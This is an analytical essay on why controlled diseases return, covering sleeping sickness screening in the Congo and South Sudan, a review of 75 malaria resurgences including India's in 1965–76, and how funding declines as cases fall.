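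Colonial governments also trapped the flies and cleared the bush where they lived. In East Africa, hunters shot wild game to remove the parasite's animal hosts. Southern Sudan adopted a cheaper method from Kenya in the late 1930s. Workers cleared blocks of riverbank, 800 by 200 yards, to confine the flies to the stretches between them, and officials paid boys to catch the flies that remained.

Reported cases across Africa fell from a peak of 60,000 in 1930 to fewer than 5,000 a year by the mid-1960s. The mobile screening teams probably deserve much of the credit, though Steverding doubts some of the official claims. In the Uele district of the Belgian Congo, conquest had displaced and starved many people before the epidemic there. The epidemic came under control about five years after medical services arrived in the mid-1920s, but by then people were also eating better and the Belgians no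 longer moved whole communities abruptly.

### Coercion and compulsory injections

According to *Controlling sleeping sickness amidst conflict and calm* (Palmer and Kingsley, 2016), governments made near-total screening possible by forcibly resettling people, keeping patients in isolation camps for years and punishing chiefs who didn't present their people for inspection. In remote parts of Southern Sudan, the camps became less harsh. Families moved in with the patients, grew food and traded, and some settlements attracted people from across the Congolese border.

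From the 1940s, French and Belgian teams also injected healthy people with pentamidine to protect them between visits. Southern Sudan adopted this method after an outbreak in 1954 at a new cotton scheme around Yambio, where farming brought people into closer contact with tsetse flies. British doctors there had long thought they needed to control the flies, but the authorities chose injections and asked WHO for an expert.

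WHO insisted on strong powers. Equatoria Province made the injections compulsory and told chiefs to prosecute people who missed an inspection and conscript them into hospital labour. Government soldiers throughout the region received two rounds of injections, even where there was no sleeping sickness, and border guards looked for travellers who hadn't had the drug. Fly control stopped. In 1962, scientists at a WHO expert meeting declared that the disease in Sudan "will be eradicated within a year". The programme had reported 43 cases from Yei and 20 from Tambura in its last two years, and WHO withdrew in 1963.

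Researchers later found that the painful, compulsory pentamidine injections gave little protection against new infections and could hide existing ones, because the drug reduced the parasites in the blood below what a microscopist could find. Pentamidine treats only the first stage of the disease, so a person whose brain was already infected could presumably pass an inspection and go home untreated. The low case counts that persuaded WHO of the drug's success may have been partly due to these hidden infections.

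### Congo: donors leave and cases appear to fall

The Democratic Republic of the Congo reports more sleeping sickness than any other country. *Trypanosomiasis Control, Democratic Republic of Congo, 1993–2003* (Lutumba et al., 2005) traces the disease there through the national programme's records, which go back to 1926. It had almost disappeared by independence in 1960. Reported cases then rose for three decades, with small peaks in 1970 and 1986.

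Foreign donors paid for more than 90% of the control programme in the 1980s. They withdrew suddenly after a massacre of students at the University of Lubumbashi in May 1990, and the number of mobile teams fell from 25 to 10. Reported cases then fell in 1990 and 1991 because fewer teams were looking. Each team examines about 40,000 people a year, so 25 teams can examine a million and 10 can examine 400,000. If 1% of villagers are infected, 25 teams would find up to 10,000 cases and 10 teams up to 4,000.

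From 1993, short-term humanitarian aid through charities such as Médecins Sans Frontières restarted some of the work. Reported cases rose steeply, partly because the teams were searching again and partly, according to Lutumba and colleagues, because transmission had increased. Even Kinshasa, the capital, reported cases. In 1998, at the peak of the epidemic, the programme screened 1,472,674 people and found 26,318 new cases.

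Belgium resumed long-term aid that year. The number of screening teams rose from 33 in 1998 to 46 in 2002, and annual spending roughly doubled to $2.8 million, about 22 cents for each of the 12.6 million people at risk. The share of them tested rose from 6% in 1993 to 19% in 2003. New cases fell to 10,900 in 2003.

Screening also became more accurate. Until 1996 the teams began by feeling people's necks for swollen glands. After that, they added the card agglutination test, which detects antibodies in a drop of blood within five minutes.

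### South Sudan: three returns

Sleeping sickness has resurged three times in what is now South Sudan since the colonial campaigns. Ruiz-Postigo, Franco and colleagues (2012), in *Human African Trypanosomiasis in South Sudan*, write that campaigns between 1920 and 1950 brought the disease under control, after more than 3,000 cases in the early 1920s. The first resurgence came within a few years, with an outbreak at the Yambio cotton scheme.

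Civil war began in 1955, but the injection campaign continued for another eight years. After WHO left, hospital staff carried on with the drugs they had, but systematic screening largely collapsed. When the war ended in 1972, church organisations drew attention to what looked like a large epidemic in the same south-western districts.

The response took years. WHO drew up a three-year plan costing $193,000, but laboratory equipment was held in customs at Port Sudan for about a year, and two European staff resigned in exasperation. Caritas, a Catholic charity that had been reporting cases since 1973, borrowed drugs and equipment from a Belgian programme in neighbouring Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). Belgian scientists estimated that the delay had caused 3,000 extra infections, which cost $1.2 million to deal with, about six times the plan's budget.

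At the request of chiefs around Yambio, the provincial commissioner imposed fines for missing inspections, ordered people to clear bush from around streams and homes, and levied a sleeping sickness tax.

A joint Sudanese-Belgian programme began in 1978 and controlled sleeping sickness by the mid-1980s. Palmer and Kingsley, who used the programme's archive and interviewed former staff, found that Belgium declined to renew it in 1988, but that staff in Yambio and Juba kept up basic screening until fighting forced them to leave in December 1990. This date is more convincing than the one given by Ruiz-Postigo and colleagues, who say that the programme collapsed when the second civil war broke out in 1983, which is hard to reconcile with its success in the mid-1980s.

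The third resurgence was the largest. In Tambura and Ezo counties, an American charity tested 66,759 people between 1995 and 2000 and found 3,287 new cases, about one person in 20. Charities tested more than 500,000 people across the south between 1998 and 2005 and treated more than 16,000. In Yei, the share of people found infected fell from 4.03% in 2002 to 0.38% in 2005.

### Separating the effect of war from the effect of screening

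War and weak screening usually occur together, so a resurgence during a war doesn't show which one caused it. In a few periods, however, screening improved as fighting intensified, or weakened as fighting eased.

In the Congo, cases fell by 59% between 1998 and 2003, while the country was fighting its second civil war and screening was expanding. In South Sudan, cases fell between 1998 and 2005 in similar circumstances. The war there ended in 2005, and charities then began to leave because the disease no longer looked like an emergency. By the end of 2010, active screening had stopped.

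Most of the Congo's national decline in cases came from Equateur-Nord, where teams tested more than half the people at risk. The programme tested only 10 to 20% in the other regions, and case numbers stayed level in Bas-Congo, Kasai and Bandundu. Cases also fell in Kinshasa and the south of Equateur, so screening coverage doesn't fully explain the decline.

This is fairly good evidence that war causes resurgences largely by stopping the screening teams. But Lutumba and colleagues had to leave out Maniema-Katanga and Province Orientale, where the war had made reports too fragmentary, so the comparison is missing the places where fighting did the most harm.

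War also helps the disease spread. Ruiz-Postigo and colleagues report that refugees and people returning from infected parts of Uganda contributed to South Sudan's epidemic in the 1970s. Palmer and Kingsley write that tsetse habitat expanded north-eastwards during the first war, and that sleeping sickness spread with it to Mundri, Torit and the outskirts of Juba.

### How less testing hides cases

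The table compares a decline with more testing in the Congo and a decline with less testing in South Sudan.

| Place and period | People tested | New cases | Cases per 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congo, 1998 | 1,472,674 | 26,318 | 18 |
| Congo, 2003 | about 2.4 million | 10,900 | 5 |
| South Sudan, 2001–05 | 399,977 | 8,664 | 22 |
| South Sudan, 2006–10 | 211,946 | 2,475 | 12 |

In the Congo, testing rose by about 60% while cases more than halved, so missed cases are unlikely to explain the decline. However, some of the extra people tested, such as those in Kinshasa, lived in areas with less disease. The share of villagers who attended screening also fell from 96% in 1998 to 78% in 2002, and nobody knows how many of the absentees were infected.

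South Sudan's cases also seem to have fallen for a time, since the number found per 1,000 tests nearly halved. But in 2010 the six centres still working tested only about 5,800 people, compared with an average of 80,000 a year in 2001–05, and found 200 cases, or 35 per 1,000. Juba's main hospital tested only 18 people, and nine of them had sleeping sickness.

The sharp rise in cases per test doesn't necessarily mean that the disease was spreading faster, because testing shifted to clinics, which test people who are already ill. Mobile teams tested 70% of the people examined in 2006 but only 8% in 2010. The same shift raised the share of new patients in the second stage from 65% to 76%. People were being diagnosed later, so they had more time to infect flies.

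After MSF's French section left in 2006, treatment stopped in Maridi, Ibba and Kotobi, and patients had to travel 200 to 300 km, which kept some of them away. Kajo Keji county had no treatment after October 2008, but cases among its residents continued to appear in other counties and in Uganda. A count based on local clinics would have recorded no cases in the county.

Official figures had been similarly wrong before. Sudan's national series has no cases for 1984, although Li Rangu hospital alone seems to have identified about 700 that year. Estimates of Africa's hidden cases at the height of the epidemic are also uncertain. WHO Africa gives 300,000, while *Human African trypanosomiasis* (Stich, Abel and Krishna, 2002) quotes a WHO figure of 500,000.

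Ruiz-Postigo and colleagues feared in 2012 that an unreported resurgence had already begun in South Sudan. Nothing on the scale of the 1990s has appeared in WHO's figures since. Büscher and colleagues write that neglecting the disease "inevitably" leads to resurgence. That is probably too strong, but a slow epidemic in places without tests would take time to appear in the figures.

### Was it colonial success followed by neglect?

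In the usual history of sleeping sickness, colonial teams almost eliminated the disease, newly independent governments lost interest or rejected colonial methods, and humanitarian organisations then brought screening back. Steverding gives a version of this history in which political instability, economic ruin and a decade of few cases led governments to stop control work.

Palmer and Kingsley think this account leaves out too much. In Southern Sudan the British had relaxed many of the harshest controls by the late 1930s, and WHO's elimination campaign of the 1950s brought back large-scale compulsion. The outbreak that prompted the campaign began under colonial rule, at a colonial cotton scheme. Officials in Yambio revived inspections, fines and bush clearing in the 1970s, when international organisations were failing to deliver.

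They also object to the lesson people draw from the curve, that only mass screening works. WHO and the charities repeatedly set aside fly control, although local officials and refugees asked for it. When the disease returned in the 1970s, few people asked why the pentamidine campaign had failed. Each organisation arrived with its own tests and drugs, acted as though little had happened before it came, and left within a decade or so.

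The criticism is persuasive about who deserves the credit and the blame, but less so as an argument against screening, because the declines in the Congo and South Sudan around 2000 came from screening and treatment with very little fly control. Lutumba and colleagues wrote in 2005 that nobody had yet shown any benefit from adding fly control to active case finding. But few programmes had tried it, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think it would not have helped.

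### The recovery since 1998

The shortage of drugs was almost as serious as the shortage of teams. By 1998 manufacturers could no longer guarantee that they would keep making the drugs. Some control programmes had spent up to 46% of their budgets on drugs before Aventis and Bayer agreed with WHO in 2001 to supply them free of charge.

Treatment also became safer. From 2001, centres in South Sudan replaced melarsoprol, an arsenic compound, with eflornithine, though eflornithine requires a difficult course in hospital. In 2010 they began combining it with a second drug, nifurtimox. Fexinidazole, a ten-day course of tablets, came later in the decade.

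The newest drug, acoziborole, is a single oral dose that works in both stages of the disease. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit developer, announced in *DRC approves the use of acoziborole* (2026) that the Congo had approved it in June for adults and adolescents. The European Medicines Agency had already given a favourable opinion, published as *New single-dose oral treatment for human African trypanosomiasis (sleeping sickness)*.

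*Transmission and cost-effectiveness modelling to estimate the progress towards elimination*, a study of Uganda, reports 37,991 cases worldwide in 1998. In 2024, countries reported 546 gambiense cases and 37 rhodesiense cases. Uganda's gambiense count fell from 2,066 in 1990 to 101 in 2010 and zero in 2020. In November 2026, WHO reported that sleeping sickness had fallen 98% since 1999 and warned that abrupt aid cuts had disrupted surveillance of neglected tropical diseases (press release republished by allAfrica, 2026).

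These low totals deserve more trust than South Sudan's did in 2010. WHO told national programmes and donors at a meeting in June 2025 that cases had reached a record low even though countries were still screening heavily. WHO has recognised at least seven countries as having eliminated gambiense sleeping sickness as a public health problem, a status that allows some cases to remain. According to a WHO summary in the online library MEDBOX, none had yet proved that transmission had stopped.

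### When can screening stop?

WHO aims to end gambiense transmission by 2030. *The journey towards elimination of gambiense human African trypanosomiasis* (Franco, Simarro and colleagues, 2014) considered this feasible because the disease is epidemiologically vulnerable and health services have the tools. WHO has no such target for the rhodesiense form, because ending its transmission would require treating or controlling large numbers of livestock and wild animals.

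Screening everybody forever isn't practical. The Congo had 46 teams and, at 40,000 people per team, would have needed 315 to examine its whole population at risk every year. Screening also becomes less efficient as it makes the disease rarer. Büscher and colleagues calculate that if one person in 1,000 is infected and a test wrongly gives a positive result in 2% of healthy people, only 4.5% of those who test positive have the disease. In a population of 100,000, that is about 95 patients among 2,100 positive tests. In most affected areas the disease is now much rarer than this, and there are about 99 false positives for each real case.

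Hasker, Lutumba and colleagues write in *Human African Trypanosomiasis in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* that clinics alone can't prevent a resurgence, but that mobile teams are neither effective nor sustainable when cases are so rare. Lutumba and colleagues had suggested longer intervals between visits, or blood surveys that look for early signs of an outbreak.

Programmes commonly screen a village until three consecutive years pass without a case. Three years is also about how long an untreated patient lives. If a team has an independent 70% chance of finding an infected person at each yearly visit, the chance of missing them three times is under 3%. The true chance is probably higher because, as with the yaws treatments, the team probably misses the same people each time.

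Symptomless carriers make the three-year rule less safe. Büscher and colleagues report that some people with gambiense infection stay healthy, and that others clear the parasite without treatment. Nobody knows how often carriers infect flies. In the earlier example, an ordinary patient infects 1.5 people in three years. If one infection in 20 produced a carrier who transmitted at a tenth of that rate for 20 years, each carrier would infect one person on average. Carriers would add only about 0.05 to the average number of new infections per case, too little to matter in an epidemic. But a single carrier could restart transmission long after a village had passed its three clear years.

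Animals may also be a source of infection. Franco and colleagues cite studies that found the gambiense parasite in livestock in Equatorial Guinea, and others that treat wild and domestic animals in Cameroon as possible reservoirs. Finding the parasite in pigs doesn't prove that pigs keep the disease going, and Büscher and colleagues still regard the role of animals as unclear.

Animals could matter even if they play only a minor role in transmission. Suppose each infected person leads to 0.8 new human infections and 0.3 animal infections, and each infected animal leads to 0.4 human infections and 0.5 animal infections. Neither people nor animals could sustain the disease alone, since 0.8 and 0.5 are both below 1. Together they just can, because the combined reproduction number (the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two table of these numbers) is about 1.03. If screening halves the number of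 infections each infected person causes, the combined number falls to 0.7 and the disease declines in both people and animals. But if screening stops while some animals are still infected, the disease can start growing again.

Institut Pasteur's *Sleeping sickness* reports that cases rose in Guinea after the Ebola epidemic that began in 2013, when surveillance relaxed. The country has since recovered, and Kagbadouno, Camara and colleagues (2026) describe its progress in *Elimination of gambiense human African trypanosomiasis as a public health problem*. Researchers in Guinea are testing tsetse flies for trypanosomes to judge whether fly control has reduced transmission, as *Xeno-monitoring the impact of Vector Control on trypanosome transmission* explains. This testing doesn't depend on people attending screening sessions.

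Melarsoprol was too dangerous to give to 2,100 people in order to treat 95 patients, so doctors had to find the parasite under a microscope before treating anyone, and they missed some patients as a result. With acoziborole, a safe single-dose drug, a health worker could treat everyone with a positive antibody test on the spot. *Why sleeping sickness pill is raising hopes in Africa* reports that researchers hope to use this "test-and-treat" approach in remote communities. It could also reach carriers whose parasites are too few to see, provided that they come for a test, but it would do nothing about infected animals. In November 2026 the Congo began training 150 health workers in Kwilu and Maï-Ndombe provinces to use the drug, according to Radio Okapi's *150 prestataires de santé formés à l’utilisation d’un nouveau traitement* (2026).

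## What 75 malaria resurgences had in common

It is usually hard to tell from a single resurgence what brings a disease back, because several things tend to go wrong at once, as they did in Sri Lanka. Cohen and colleagues tried to address this by collecting every documented malaria resurgence and comparing the causes suggested for each. Their review is the main evidence for the view that malaria returns mostly because control programmes weaken, and much less often because insecticides or drugs stop working.

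### Finding and sorting the resurgences

In August 2011 the reviewers searched PubMed and several other databases, including WHO's library, for "malaria" together with any form of the words "resurgence" or "re-emergence". They accepted articles in English, French or Spanish and also checked reference lists. Of the 927 different records they found, they read 393 in full and kept 208 that described a sustained rise in malaria after control measures had suppressed it. These reports covered 75 resurgences in 61 countries, from Spain in 1936 to Panama in 2001. Half of the resurgences began in the 1960s or 1970s, the decades around the end of the global eradication programme.

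Two reviewers then sorted the suggested causes into three classes, which match the three ways the controlled reproduction number, Rc, can rise above 1 again. The programme can do less, insecticides and drugs can work less well, or the basic reproduction number, R0, can rise because of changes in people, mosquitoes or climate. One resurgence could have causes in all three classes.

| Suggested cause | Resurgences, out of 75 |
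|---|---|
| **Weakened control programme** | **68 (91%)** |
| Shortage of money or other resources | 37 |
| Complacency or poor execution | 32 |
| War or disaster | 17 |
| Deliberate end to control | 17 |
| Residents stopped cooperating | 7 |
| Unknown or unstated | 7 |
| **Higher potential for transmission** | **44 (59%)** |
| Movement of people or mosquitoes | 32 |
| Farming, dams and other development | 19 |
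| Climate or weather | 11 |
| War or civil strife | 8 |
| Worsening poverty | 5 |
| **Resistance and other technical problems** | **24 (32%)** |
| Drug resistance | 15 |
| Insecticide resistance | 14 |

The review has several small numerical errors, none of which changes the order of the causes. Its abstract attributes 39 of the 68 programme failures (57%) to resource constraints, while the main text gives 37 (54%). The number of resurgences with technical problems is 24 in the abstract but 23 in the text. The text also gives 17 out of 75 as 41%, when it is 23%.

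"Weakened control programme" covers very different events. In Zanzibar, a WHO-supported spraying programme cut the share of people with parasites from 76% in 1957 to under 5% in 1967. The islands' leader, Sheikh Karume, then suspended it because he believed Africans were "malaria-proof", and by 1973 the share on the main island was back to 54%. In French Guiana, cockroaches and other household pests became resistant to the insecticide, and people who saw them survive lost faith in the spraying. Other programmes were pilot projects that ended on schedule. The 91% therefore includes resurgences that did not come from neglect, and only about half of the 75 involved a reported shortage of money.

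Robert Newman, who then headed WHO's malaria programme, went further than the review in a commentary published with it, *Relegating malaria resurgences to history* (Newman, 2012). He wrote that the greatest threats to malaria control "are not biological, but financial". He may well be right, but the review can't establish that, because half the resurgences had no reported funding problem.

### How much the percentages can show

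Simple arithmetic suggests that lapses in control matter a great deal. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that R0 is 5 and control measures prevent 84% of onward infections, so that Rc is 0.8. If the measures lose a fifth of their effect, they prevent only 67% and Rc doubles to 1.6. If R0 rises by a fifth instead, to 6, Rc is 0.96 and malaria keeps falling. But the arithmetic is the same whether the measures lose effect because spray teams skip houses or because mosquitoes survive the spray. Distinguishing programme failure from resistance therefore takes evidence from each place, and that evidence is limited.

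The 208 reports made 273 claims about causes. They supported only 45 (16%) with a substantial analysis and asserted the rest. The review counts a passing mention of a funding shortage the same as a conclusion from years of study. It also doesn't rank causes. Tulu thought that warming was the main cause of the resurgence at Debre Zeit in Ethiopia, but the review lists that resurgence under both funding and climate, with equal weight.

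Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that authors may have favoured the causes they studied, and that people who worked for a control programme may have been reluctant to blame it, which would make the 91% figure too low. Other biases would make it too high. A search for "resurgence" finds authors who already thought of the disease as returning after control, and may miss those who wrote about an "epidemic" caused by heavy rain. The review team also had a stake in the answer, because several of them worked for the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity that the Gates Foundation funded to help countries maintain their gains against malaria.

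The review's response to doubts about its evidence is that the careful studies point the same way. Of the 45 claims with a substantial analysis, 27 (60%) concerned weakened programmes, 15 higher transmission potential and three technical problems. The 60% is a share of claims, so it is better compared with the 221 causes in the table above than with the 91%, which is a share of resurgences. Of those 221 causes, 53% concern weakened programmes, 34% transmission potential and 13% resistance. A slightly larger share of the better-supported claims therefore concerns programme failure. These claims aren't independent, though, because one detailed study could supply several of the 45. Three claims about resistance are also too few to show that it seldom matters, especially as detecting it would have required testing mosquitoes or parasites at the time.

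Yukich and Chitnis (2017), in *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination*, point out a more basic limit: the review leaves out programmes that cut back without a resurgence. If 100 programmes weakened and 68 of them had a resurgence, the risk would be 68%. If 1,000 weakened and the same 68 had a resurgence, it would be about 7%. The review is consistent with either case. Without knowing how often programmes weakened where malaria stayed away, we can't even tell from the review whether weakening raises the risk. Cohen and colleagues note that only four of 50 programmes known to have eliminated malaria appear among their 75 resurgences.

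### India, 1965 to 1976

Of the resurgences in the review whose causes are seriously disputed, India's was the largest. *Burden of Malaria in India* (2007) gives an estimate of 75 million cases in 1947. Reported cases fell to about 100,000 in 1965 and then rose to 6.47 million by 1976, doubling every 22 months on average. With a 60-day generation time, that corresponds to an Rc of only about 1.06. Almost any of the proposed causes could have produced growth that slow, so the evidence for one over another has to come from dates and places. The review lists seven kinds of cause for India, across all three classes.

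Cohen and colleagues emphasise the supply of DDT. USAID, the American aid agency, had provided it for the eradication programme from the end of the 1950s. When that commitment ended, they write, India could neither buy nor make enough, leaving it more than 30% short in 1965–66. Their main source is Sharma and Mehrotra (1986), who say in *Malaria resurgence in India* that a DDT shortage kept the programme from containing the outbreaks of 1965 and later years.

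Indian parliamentary records confirm the shortage but make its cause less clear. The Public Accounts Committee, in its *Hundred and First Report* (1970), described American aid as continuing as long-term loans. India imported 70% of its insecticide, mostly from the United States, and every year from 1964–65 supplies arrived between seven months and two years after officials proposed an order. A health official blamed the 1965 war with Pakistan and, when the committee replied that the war had lasted 18 days, added shipping problems, a lack of foreign currency and slow negotiations with foreign firms. India seems to have had trouble ordering and paying for DDT, and may not have lost its supplier.

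The table shows that the need for DDT grew while imports shrank. A "unit" was a malaria team responsible for 1.3 to 1.5 million people. The import figures are for financial years beginning in April.

| Year | Confirmed cases | Units temporarily returned to spraying | DDT imports (million rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | more than 110,000 | none listed | 18.5 |
| 1965 | about 100,000 | 11.6 | 14.7 |
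| 1966 | about 148,000 | 16.7 | 13.6 |
| 1967 | about 279,000 | 24.0 | 15.8 |

The quantity probably fell more than the value, because the rupee lost more than a third of its dollar value in June 1966.

But the DDT shortage came too late to have started the resurgence. Confirmed cases were already rising in 1964, from about 87,000 the year before, and government auditors dated the first local outbreaks to that year. Part of that rise may have come from better laboratory work, since a large backlog of unexamined blood slides had built up between 1961 and 1963.

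The withdrawal of spraying is the most obvious possible cause. According to Sharma and Mehrotra, the programme considered malaria eradicated from 88% of India by 1964. In those areas it relied on surveillance, which the general health services were supposed to take over. The Chadha Committee had doubted in 1963 that they were ready. In 1969 a health official admitted to the Public Accounts Committee that the handover had not worked in many areas, for lack of money, staff and buildings. In Rajasthan, an emergency ban on recruitment left many surveillance posts vacant.

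Careless spraying explains the timing less well. As early as 1960, American consultants found that teams were missing locked houses and accepting refusals too readily. Officials later caught some staff recording unsprayed houses as sprayed. But the committee judged that the programme had made satisfactory progress until 1963–64, so these faults hadn't prevented the decline in malaria. They would have mattered more once most of the country depended on finding every case.

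### Were India's mosquitoes resistant?

The location of India's resurgence seems at first to support DDT resistance as an explanation. By the time of the 1970 report, India had decided to return about 71 units, covering roughly 100 million people, to general spraying. Seven neighbouring states contained 94% of these units, and four of the seven (Gujarat, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Rajasthan) contained 70%. In all four, scientists had found DDT resistance in *Anopheles culicifacies*, the mosquito that also carried malaria in Sri Lanka. They had found it in Gujarat as early as 1959.

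However, there are reasons to doubt that this overlap means resistance caused the resurgence. The returned units had all left the attack phase, so spraying had already brought malaria very low there. Uttar Pradesh and Bihar had almost a quarter of the returned units but don't appear in the committee's list of places where *A. culicifacies* was resistant. An official described the resistant areas in Gujarat and Maharashtra as small. Scientists may also have tested more mosquitoes where malaria persisted, which would create an overlap even if resistance wasn't the cause. In some resistant areas extra rounds of spraying still stopped transmission, though in one part of Maharashtra even very thorough spraying failed.

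Sharma and Mehrotra conclude that the outbreaks came before resistance was a serious problem. They found that malaria returned in regions without resistant mosquitoes and in towns that didn't use insecticides against mosquitoes. Local councils were responsible for malaria control in the towns. They mainly put oil on the water where larvae lived, and had too little oil and too few staff. Nasir and colleagues report that malaria resurged in ten cities in 1965. Neither DDT resistance nor the shortage of DDT can explain those outbreaks. Malaria spread from the towns into the countryside.

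In 1981 Chapin and Wasserstrom argued in *Nature* that insecticides sprayed on crops had bred resistant mosquitoes, which brought malaria back in India and Central America. Sharma and Mehrotra challenged them in a letter, *Return of malaria* (1982), and the exchange ended with Chapin and Wasserstrom's *Final words on malaria's return* (1983). In 1986 Sharma and Mehrotra wrote that the resurgence began before India introduced high-yielding crop varieties and was unrelated to cotton, rice or intensive farming. India's health minister told parliament in 1969 that chronic DDT poisoning was a smaller problem there than in countries that had used large quantities on farms for years. The minister was defending DDT, but the remark suggests that farm use was still fairly modest when malaria began to return.

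These dates explain how the resurgence began much better than they explain how it became so large. About 97% of the increase in reported cases between 1965 and 1976 came after 1967, when both resistance and farm use of insecticides had more time to spread. *A historical perspective of malaria policy and control in India*, a recent history, puts insecticide resistance first among the causes of the 1976 peak and also mentions urban growth, migration and an irregular supply of DDT. Chloroquine resistance is a poorer explanation because doctors first reported it in 1973, in the north-eastern state of Assam.

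Resistance also made control more expensive. Malathion, the replacement that officials were testing in the worst areas, cost 16 times as much as DDT, so a programme that already struggled to pay for DDT could afford to protect far fewer people. Similarly, in Nicaragua, resistance to two insecticides had coincided with a shortage of funds, and malaria returned to its original level. In cases like these, the effects of resistance and lack of money are hard to separate. Cohen and colleagues accept that resistance raised costs, but argue that it wasn't the main cause of resurgence because determined programmes were able to regain control. Indonesia did so despite resistance to both insecticides and drugs.

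Sharma and Mehrotra estimate that spraying could have ended transmission for 91% of India's population, but that it failed for the other 9% even after 12 to 14 years of regular use. These people, perhaps 45 million, would have been a lasting source of infection for the districts that had stopped spraying.

Most plausibly, India withdrew spraying before its surveillance was ready, the DDT shortage then kept it from containing the first outbreaks, and resistance made recovery slower and more expensive. This broadly supports the review's classification of India as a programme failure, but the classification doesn't distinguish between the lack of clinics, DDT and urban mosquito control, which are separate failures with different remedies.

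### Newer tests

Since 2012, researchers have tried to study what happens when malaria control stops, rather than collect explanations afterwards. Yukich and Chitnis found few published studies of withdrawal and no completed randomised trials. Only one of the controlled studies they found reported no resurgence in a place where malaria hadn't been eliminated. Teams in that study sprayed houses for about three years in an area with low transmission, where the mosquitoes mostly bit animals. Reported malaria fell by nearly 90%. After the spraying ended, cases still gradually returned to the level of an unsprayed area over almost ten years.

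Researchers simulated malaria among 10,000 people in a setting based on western Kenya. In each run, insecticide-treated bed nets were given out every three years, and the simulation continued for 20 years after distribution stopped. The researchers varied the original level of transmission, the use of nets, the number of imported infections and the quality of treatment and testing. Malaria resurged in 55% of 100,776 runs, and in 36% of the runs where it had first been eliminated.

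The 55% is too high as an estimate of the risk of resurgence after withdrawal. In a quarter of the runs nobody had used nets, and 93% of those counted as resurgences because malaria was still common. Without them the figure is 42%. Even that is a share of the scenarios the modellers chose to run, and the mix of real programmes may be quite different. The contrast between scenarios is more useful. Malaria resurged in 22% of runs where people had originally received one infectious bite every ten years, and in 90% where they had received five a year.

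In 2015, WHO's malaria advisers considered a literature review and what looks like the same model. *Malaria Policy Advisory Committee to the WHO* (2016) reports that stopping mosquito control carried a high risk of resurgence in most settings, even where there was less than one local case per 1,000 people a year. The risk was low only where transmission had always been weak, few infections arrived from elsewhere, and surveillance and treatment were good.

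Funding gaps provide a more direct test, because spraying stops for reasons that have little to do with malaria itself. On Bioko Island, in Equatorial Guinea, a funding gap stopped spraying for a year. *Impact of a one-year interruption to vector control on Bioko Island* reports that cases rose by nearly 50% and that the share of people infected returned to levels last seen about ten years earlier. By the end of 2024, after control had resumed, monthly cases were back to roughly what the earlier trend predicted. In northern Benin, a spraying programme ended after 2016, partly in the hope that the long dry season would preserve the gains. *Upsurge of malaria transmission after indoor residual spraying withdrawal in Atacora region* found about three times as many malaria mosquitoes in 2018 as in 2016, and more infectious bites. The study compares only two years, so weather could account for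 some of the difference.

Lack of money also seems to be a common reason for cutting back. *Strategies and approaches to vector control in nine malaria-eliminating countries* found that most reductions in mosquito control resulted from budget constraints rather than risk assessments, and that reduced spraying contributed to resurgences in several of the countries.

But much of the newer work still collects opinions. *Resurgence of malaria in the Amhara Region, Ethiopia (2014–2024)* describes a marked increase in malaria since 2018 and suggests that earlier success may have made the programme less vigilant. *Understanding malaria resurgence in the Amhara Region, northwestern Ethiopia* asked experts, health workers and residents about the causes. They mentioned environmental change, fragile health services, conflict and Covid-19, and the study presents their answers as hypotheses for others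 to test.

Eastern Uganda is a clear exception to the pattern of programme failure. *Dramatic resurgence of malaria after 7 years of intensive vector control interventions* describes a rise in Tororo that began while the programme was still spraying, though with a different insecticide.

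## Why money and attention fall as cases fall

Authors blamed a shortage of money for about half of the 75 malaria resurgences in the review, and in some of those places funding fell because the campaign had worked. Cohen and colleagues call this the "out of sight, out of mind" paradox. As a programme succeeds, fewer people see the disease, and funding the programme becomes harder to justify.

### How the cycle works

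A programme's costs depend mostly on how many people it protects and tests, not on how many are infected. Suppose a district spends $200,000 a year on testing 100,000 people. If 10% of them are infected, each case costs $20 to find. If control brings the share down to 0.01%, the same testing finds ten cases at $20,000 each. Judged by cost per case, the staff look a thousand times less efficient, even though they are working just as well.

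Spending on the Congo's sleeping sickness programme roughly doubled after 1998 while cases fell. The cost per new case therefore rose from about $50 to about $260, although testing one person still cost about a dollar.

When a district has only ten cases a year, few voters know anyone who has had the disease, and hospitals are asking for money for other things. The programme's main benefit is the cases it prevents, which nobody can count directly. So the government or donor moves the budget elsewhere, and the skilled staff move too. Those who stay lose practice, and a microscopist who sees one infected slide a year is likely to miss it.

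Cutbacks weaken detection, which hides the damage. For example, if infections grow by 40% a year after a cutback while testing falls by 30% a year, and the number of cases found is proportional to both, the count changes by a factor of 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98 a year. After four years, the reported count would be 8% lower, although infections would have almost quadrupled. An official who looked only at the count would conclude that the cut was safe. Reported sleeping sickness fell in the Congo in 1990 and 1991 for much the same reason, after donors left.

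Iran is a recent example of weak detection, although its rise in cases was not hidden. It had no indigenous malaria from 2018 to 2021, then 1,439 locally acquired cases in 2022 and 2,528 in 2023. According to WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025), an upsurge in neighbouring Pakistan, a lack of funding and trouble buying supplies all contributed. With fewer resources, staff diagnosed patients late and struggled to investigate cases. They could no longer tell whether an infection came directly from an imported case or meant that malaria was established again.

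The case count stays misleadingly low until so many people are ill or dying that clinics can't miss them. Funding often returns at that point, but the programme now needs more of it and has to hire and train people to replace the staff it lost.

### Monrovia, Kenya, Thailand and Swaziland

In Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, an American-led campaign cut admissions at the public hospital (presumably only those for malaria) by about 95% between 1945 and 1947. The programme then came to seem too expensive, and in 1948 it lost 80% of its budget. By 1950, an assessment had concluded that the remaining work was having no effect on transmission.

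A fifth of the money bought none of the benefit, which is a likely result given the arithmetic of transmission. In the earlier example, R0 is 5 and full control prevents 84% of onward infections, so Rc is 0.8. If the effect is proportional to spending, a fifth of the budget prevents about 17%, and Rc is about 4.2. In the simple model used earlier, infection then settles at 76% of the population, compared with 80% if the programme had closed, so most of the remaining money is wasted.

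In the highlands of western Kenya, malaria spraying stopped mainly because of its cost rather than its success. Three rounds with the insecticide dieldrin, supported by WHO, had reduced the share of people with parasites to between 0.5 and 2%. In 1957 the local government became responsible for the cost, which was as large as the district's entire health budget. It stopped spraying, and by 1959 there had been a "striking increase" in malaria. The district could never have afforded the programme, and its planners should have known that before the first round.

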